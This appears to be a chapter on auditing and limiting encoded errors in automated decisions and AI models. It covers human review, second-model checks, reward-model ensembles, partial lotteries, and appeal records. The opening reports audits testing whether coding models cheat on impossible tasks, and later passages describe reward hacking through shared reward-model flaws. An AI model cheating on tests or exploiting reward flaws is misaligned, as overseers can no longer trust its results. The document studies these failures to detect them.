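The results of an automated audit can depend on how it is set up. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether coding models would cheat on impossible tasks, and varied the background material given to the auditing AI. In one case, giving the auditor records of a model's behaviour on a similar test raised the model's cheating score from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. A short description of that test alone produced most of the increase. Giving the auditor a real codebase, to make its scenarios more realistic, lowered another score from 4.8 to 1.3. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on scores for sycophancy or for following harmful instructions. A low score may therefore mean only that the auditor did not test the right scenario.

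### Comparing the methods

The method an auditor chooses depends largely on whether they already suspect a specific error, and on whether they can run the model, retrain it or only read its past decisions.

| Method | What it can detect | Access needed | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | Common errors | Past decisions | Rare errors, and any that the reviewer shares |
| Sorting outcomes by group and position | Gaps that an overall average hides | Past decisions and applicants' details | Groups that nobody recorded, and whether a gap is justified |
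| Replaying cases through other models | People whom many models reject | Stored inputs and several models | Whether the rejections are mistakes |
| Scoring every one-token answer | Strong preferences for particular words | A reward model's scores | Preferences that appear only in longer answers |
| Counterfactual pairs | Whether a chosen feature changes the output | Ability to run the model on invented cases | Features that nobody suspects, and whether the feature should matter |
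| Automated search for features | Preferences that nobody suspected | A reward model's scores | Topics left out of the search, and biases that the AI judge shares |
| Written marking guide | A reward model's main preferences | A reward model's scores | Rare quirks |
| Retraining with other data, seeds or raters | Arbitrary decisions | Training data and computing power | Errors that every version repeats |
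| Automated audit | Unwanted behaviour in conversation | Chat, and preferably control over the input format | Scenarios that the auditor doesn't try |

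## What limits the harm once an error is encoded?

Tests will not find every error, so organisations also need protection against the errors that tests miss. They can have people review the model's decisions, compare those decisions with a second model's, combine several reward models, or randomise some choices. If all of these fail, they have to repair the damage.

### Do human reviewers catch a model's mistakes?

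Suppose the bank keeps its model of officer 17 and has one of the original hundred officers, chosen at random, review each decision. The officers are busy, so they accept nine decisions in ten without thinking and reconsider the tenth. Of the 10,000 seasonal workers whom the model refuses, the officers reconsider 1,000 and give loans to 990. But they also reconsider 99,000 people whom the model rightly approved. Each officer still has a blind spot, so together they wrongly refuse 990 of these people. These new errors offset the 990 corrections, so the bank still makes 10,000 errors.

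Reviewing only the refusals would avoid the 990 new errors, but 9,010 seasonal workers would still go without loans. Reviewers also make errors, either by accepting a model's mistakes or by overruling its correct decisions.

In practice, overrides often make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who had an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants on bail. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of them did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An organisation could gain a lot by identifying the reviewers whose overrides improve on its algorithm, but it would need a record of overrides, which Earnest did not keep.

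Hiring shows a similar pattern. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment software, cites a study of 15 service companies in which managers who made exceptions more often made worse hires on average. Such results do not prove that less discretion is always better, according to the review.

Deference to algorithms is just as well documented, and not only in the hiring experiment where people followed a biased AI. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2023) compared bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases without one. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because a judge who releases someone can point to the advice if things go wrong. Judges also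 differed in how closely they followed the advice, which widened the gap between Black and White defendants with identical risk scores.

Better models may make reviewers less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when both had a higher-quality one. The researchers called this "falling asleep at the wheel".

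Review has worked best where the reviewer had information that the model lacked. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a tool that scored phone reports of possible child abuse or neglect. A fault made the tool miscalculate some facts about families' past contact with child welfare services. The call workers could see the correct history in their own system and were free to contradict the tool, which reduced the effect of the wrong scores.

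In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that an AI was right most of the time but not always, then tested simple procedures meant to help them spot its mistakes. The procedures gave no overall advantage, although in one of the two studies, seeing arguments for both answers helped when the AI was wrong. The researchers also reanalysed data from earlier, more hopeful work and found that the people checking the AI had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve. At the bank, an officer who phones the applicant has a better chance of catching an error than one who rereads the same form with the model's decision at the top.

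### How much does a second model add?

A cheaper check is to run a second model on every case and ask a person to look only when the two disagree. This misses every case that both models get wrong. For yes-or-no decisions, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of such cases as:

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

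Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.09*r*. The table shows the results for 1,000 decisions, of which the first model gets 100 wrong.

| Correlation between errors | Both models wrong | First model's errors exposed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
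| 0.1 | 19 | 81 | 81 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 36 | 36 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

When the correlation between the two models' errors is low, at 0.1, the second opinion exposes 81 of the 100 errors. At 0.6 it exposes only 36, so most errors go through, apparently confirmed by both models. Someone also has to sort out the false alarms, where the first model is right and the second is wrong.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got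 wrong, and the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also had models mark each other's answers. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. In a simulated job market, 20 employers each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if employers had chosen at random. The employers all used the same job description, so some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

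*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds the same problem. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine AI judges tested by Kohli agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar ability would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed.

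Choosing a second model from a different company, as is often suggested, did little to stop both models from accepting the same false claims when Gorbett and colleagues tested it. They used 15 models from five families and read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' own error rates mattered about as much as the correlation, and the share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A developer should therefore measure how often a particular pair fails together, because whether the models come from different companies is a poor guide.

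Measuring whether models share errors usually requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this by asking each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this must share an error. The method catches only contradictions, so it would miss an error shared by two models that consistently reject seasonal workers.

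*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, points out that no method of choosing between the models' answers can help when all of them are wrong. This almost never happened on multiple-choice questions, where a model may pick the right option by luck. It did happen in open-ended mathematics and programming, 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs of models implied.

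### Can several reward models protect against one bad one?

Developers can train several reward models and combine their scores, so that an answer cannot win by exploiting a flaw in only one. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three rules in use: take the average, take the lowest score, or take the average and subtract a penalty that grows with the spread of the scores. The first two work like this on some invented answers:

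| Answer | Three reward models' scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and plain | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Poor, but exploits a flaw in one model | 8, 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Poor, but exploits a flaw that all three share | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Excellent, but one model wrongly marks it down | 6, 6, 0 | 4 | 0 |

Averaging still ranks the second answer above the first. With one flawed reward model, the developer would need at least six sound ones to bring the second answer's average below 3. Taking the lowest score rejects the second answer at once, but it also rejects the excellent fourth answer, because one low score is enough to reject an answer. Similarly, if the bank lent only to people whom all hundred officers approved, it would refuse all million applicants, since every type of applicant has one officer who misjudges it.

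Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models, which score a language model's answers, easily come to share flaws. They trained a small language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text. They then made five reward models from each version. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one reward model picked the best of several answers, others built from the same version also overrated its choices, while those built from a different version scored them much lower.

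Reward models built on different base models gave better protection than models that shared one. When reward models were used to pick summaries, the chosen summaries beat ordinary ones 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a base model and 90% with five built on different base models. Using the lowest score generally worked less well than other ways of combining the models' scores.

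Some flaws survived even when the combined score came from reward models with five different bases. Lists made up about 8% of both the answers raters preferred and the answers they rejected, so the raters had shown no preference for lists. After RLHF with the combined score, about half of the language model's answers were lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had pushed the answers so far from the rated examples that all the reward models made errors in the same direction.

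*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains this pattern. It proves that as developers average more independently trained reward models, the result of training approaches what they would get from the average of all the reward models their method could produce. The guaranteed upper limit on the remaining gap shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so using four times as many halves that limit. The errors cancel out if the average of all possible models is accurate, but if it is biased, adding models only brings training closer to the bias.

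Developers cannot detect such a bias by checking whether the reward models agree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that an error common to every judge produces exactly the same scores as a real difference in quality. Raters' votes, similarly, could not separate a shared liking for bullet points from better answers. Developers need some outside measure of quality to find the bias.

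Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five automated judges on 120 mathematics problems, each with 32 candidate answers. Averaging their scores picked a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, the lowest-score rule for 10.8% and the best single judge for 7.5%, differences small enough to be chance. The percentages are low because a weak language model wrote the answers, and only 41% of problems had any correct candidate. Averaged over all the judges, panels of five beat single judges by 2.8 points, so combining judges helped a little, but the choice of rule made no clear difference.

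Reward models built on different companies' language models should share fewer flaws than ones that differ only in a random seed. Using several sizes of model from one family is less promising. Christian and colleagues found Llama's leaning towards "Freedom" and Gemma's towards "Love" in all 21 pairs of language models they compared, and the gap mostly grew with size. A panel of reward models built only on Gemma would probably keep the preference for "Love" however many members it had.

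### Should some decisions be left to chance?

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose drawing lots for some jobs, benefits or medical treatments, so that the same mistake does not shut out the same people every time. They start from the fact that a score often cannot identify the right answer, which human reviewers and second models are both used to find.

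Part of this argument comes from the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have a claim to something scarce, and that a slightly stronger claim does not cancel a weaker one. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other 49%. Always giving it to the first leaves the second with no chance of getting it, whereas a lottery weighted by the strength of their claims gives both a chance.

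Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair. If one patient had a 99% chance of survival and another had a 1% chance, few people would accept a draw that the second patient might win. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the strongest candidates and draws lots only among people near the cutoff.

Suppose four employers use the same scores to rank the same 100 applicants, and each has 20 interviews to offer. Under a partial lottery, each employer interviews the top 10 and fills the other 10 places by drawing lots among the applicants ranked 11 to 30.

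| Rank | Share who would do the job well | Interviews with a fixed cutoff | Interviews with the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 70% | 4 | 4 |
| 11–20 | 60% | 4 | 2 on average |
| 21–30 | 50% | 0 | 2 on average |
| 31–100 | Lower | 0 | 0 |

Of the 20 people each employer interviews, the number who would do the job well falls from 13 with the fixed cutoff to an average of 12.5 with the lottery, so accuracy drops from 65% to 62.5%. The applicant ranked 25th, whom every employer used to reject, now has a 94% chance of at least one interview (1 − 0.5⁴). That chance depends on the employers drawing separately. If their software supplier drew once for all four, half the people in the lottery would again get no interviews.

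The loss of accuracy from drawing lots can be smaller in real data. Jain and colleagues used Swiss records to choose a quarter of unemployed people for extra help, aiming to pick those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Choosing strictly by score was right 63.3% of the time. Drawing lots for half the places near the cutoff lowered accuracy by 0.8%.

They also tried using disagreement between models to decide who should enter the lottery. They trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data, gave places to everyone all 11 chose, and drew lots for the remaining places, with better odds for people chosen by more versions. For one kind of model, this put 32% of the places into the lottery and reduced accuracy only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

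The main objection is that random selection is no fairer to the better candidate. In the example, the applicants ranked 11 to 20 lose half their interviews to people who are somewhat less likely to do well. Jain and colleagues reply that these losses may not be real, because a score that looks precise may not separate the candidates. Employers can check this by comparing how people hired from the two groups perform. If the higher-ranked group consistently does better, its members have a fair complaint.

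A partial lottery also does little about a confident error. The model trained on officer 17's files scores seasonal workers far below the cutoff, so they never enter the draw. Retraining it on samples of those files would not help, since every version would refuse them. The bank could reach them only by approving a random sample of all the applicants it refuses. A lender can also discover its wrong refusals this way.

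### Appeals, records and repair

An appeal gives one person a second decision, and it can change the result only if it brings in new facts or a different judge. Appeals can also be evidence of a wider error. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 seasonal workers appeal and the bank's staff overturn nearly every refusal. Treating these as separate cases corrects about 200 errors, but if someone sorts the successful appeals by occupation, the bank can find the other 9,800 workers, most of whom will never complain.

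It can do that only if it has kept the right records.

| Record | Use in a repair |
|---|---|
| The facts about the applicant, as the model received them | Running a corrected model on the same case |
| The model version and threshold in force that day | Finding every decision that the faulty version made |
| The score, the decision and any human override | Separating people whose result would change from those whose result would not |
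| The reason given to the applicant | Correcting false explanations |
| Contact details, and a list of anyone who received the score | Telling the people affected and the organisations that relied on it |
| What happened afterwards | Checking whether the corrected model is any better |

Keeping all these files for years means a data breach could expose applicants' information. Without them, though, the bank could stop the error but could not identify the people it had harmed.

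Rerunning old cases shows which decisions were wrong when the right answer can be calculated, as it could for Equifax's wrong date. Otherwise people have to reconsider old decisions, and they will rarely have time for all of them. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested software that ranks hiring decisions by how strongly bias seems to have affected each one. Reviewers who started at the top found half of the harmed candidates in the first 1% of decisions and 55% in the first 5%, compared with 6% in a random 5%. Because they found few more after the first 1%, reviewers with limited time would still miss many of the harmed candidates.

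The model itself may take an afternoon to fix. One change stops the bank from refusing seasonal workers, and OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier version of ChatGPT. But a fix can spread a new mistake just as quickly, so the bank should first run the changed model on stored cases and check whose results differ.

Fixing the error does not undo the harm it has already caused. If the error lasted three years, the bank has refused 30,000 seasonal workers. Some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and others will have given up whatever they needed the money for. Those who never got a loan also have no repayment record to show the next lender. Jain and colleagues call this effect "patterned inequality", in which one favourable decision makes the next more likely and early differences last. The bank can invite these workers to reapply and compensate them for costs they can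 prove, but its new model does not change other lenders' scores.

Errors in a language model are harder still to repair, because people may have acted on its answers and the developer often cannot tell who did. The answers may also have entered the training data for later models, as the goblins did, in which case the developer has to find and remove those examples as well as restore an old version.
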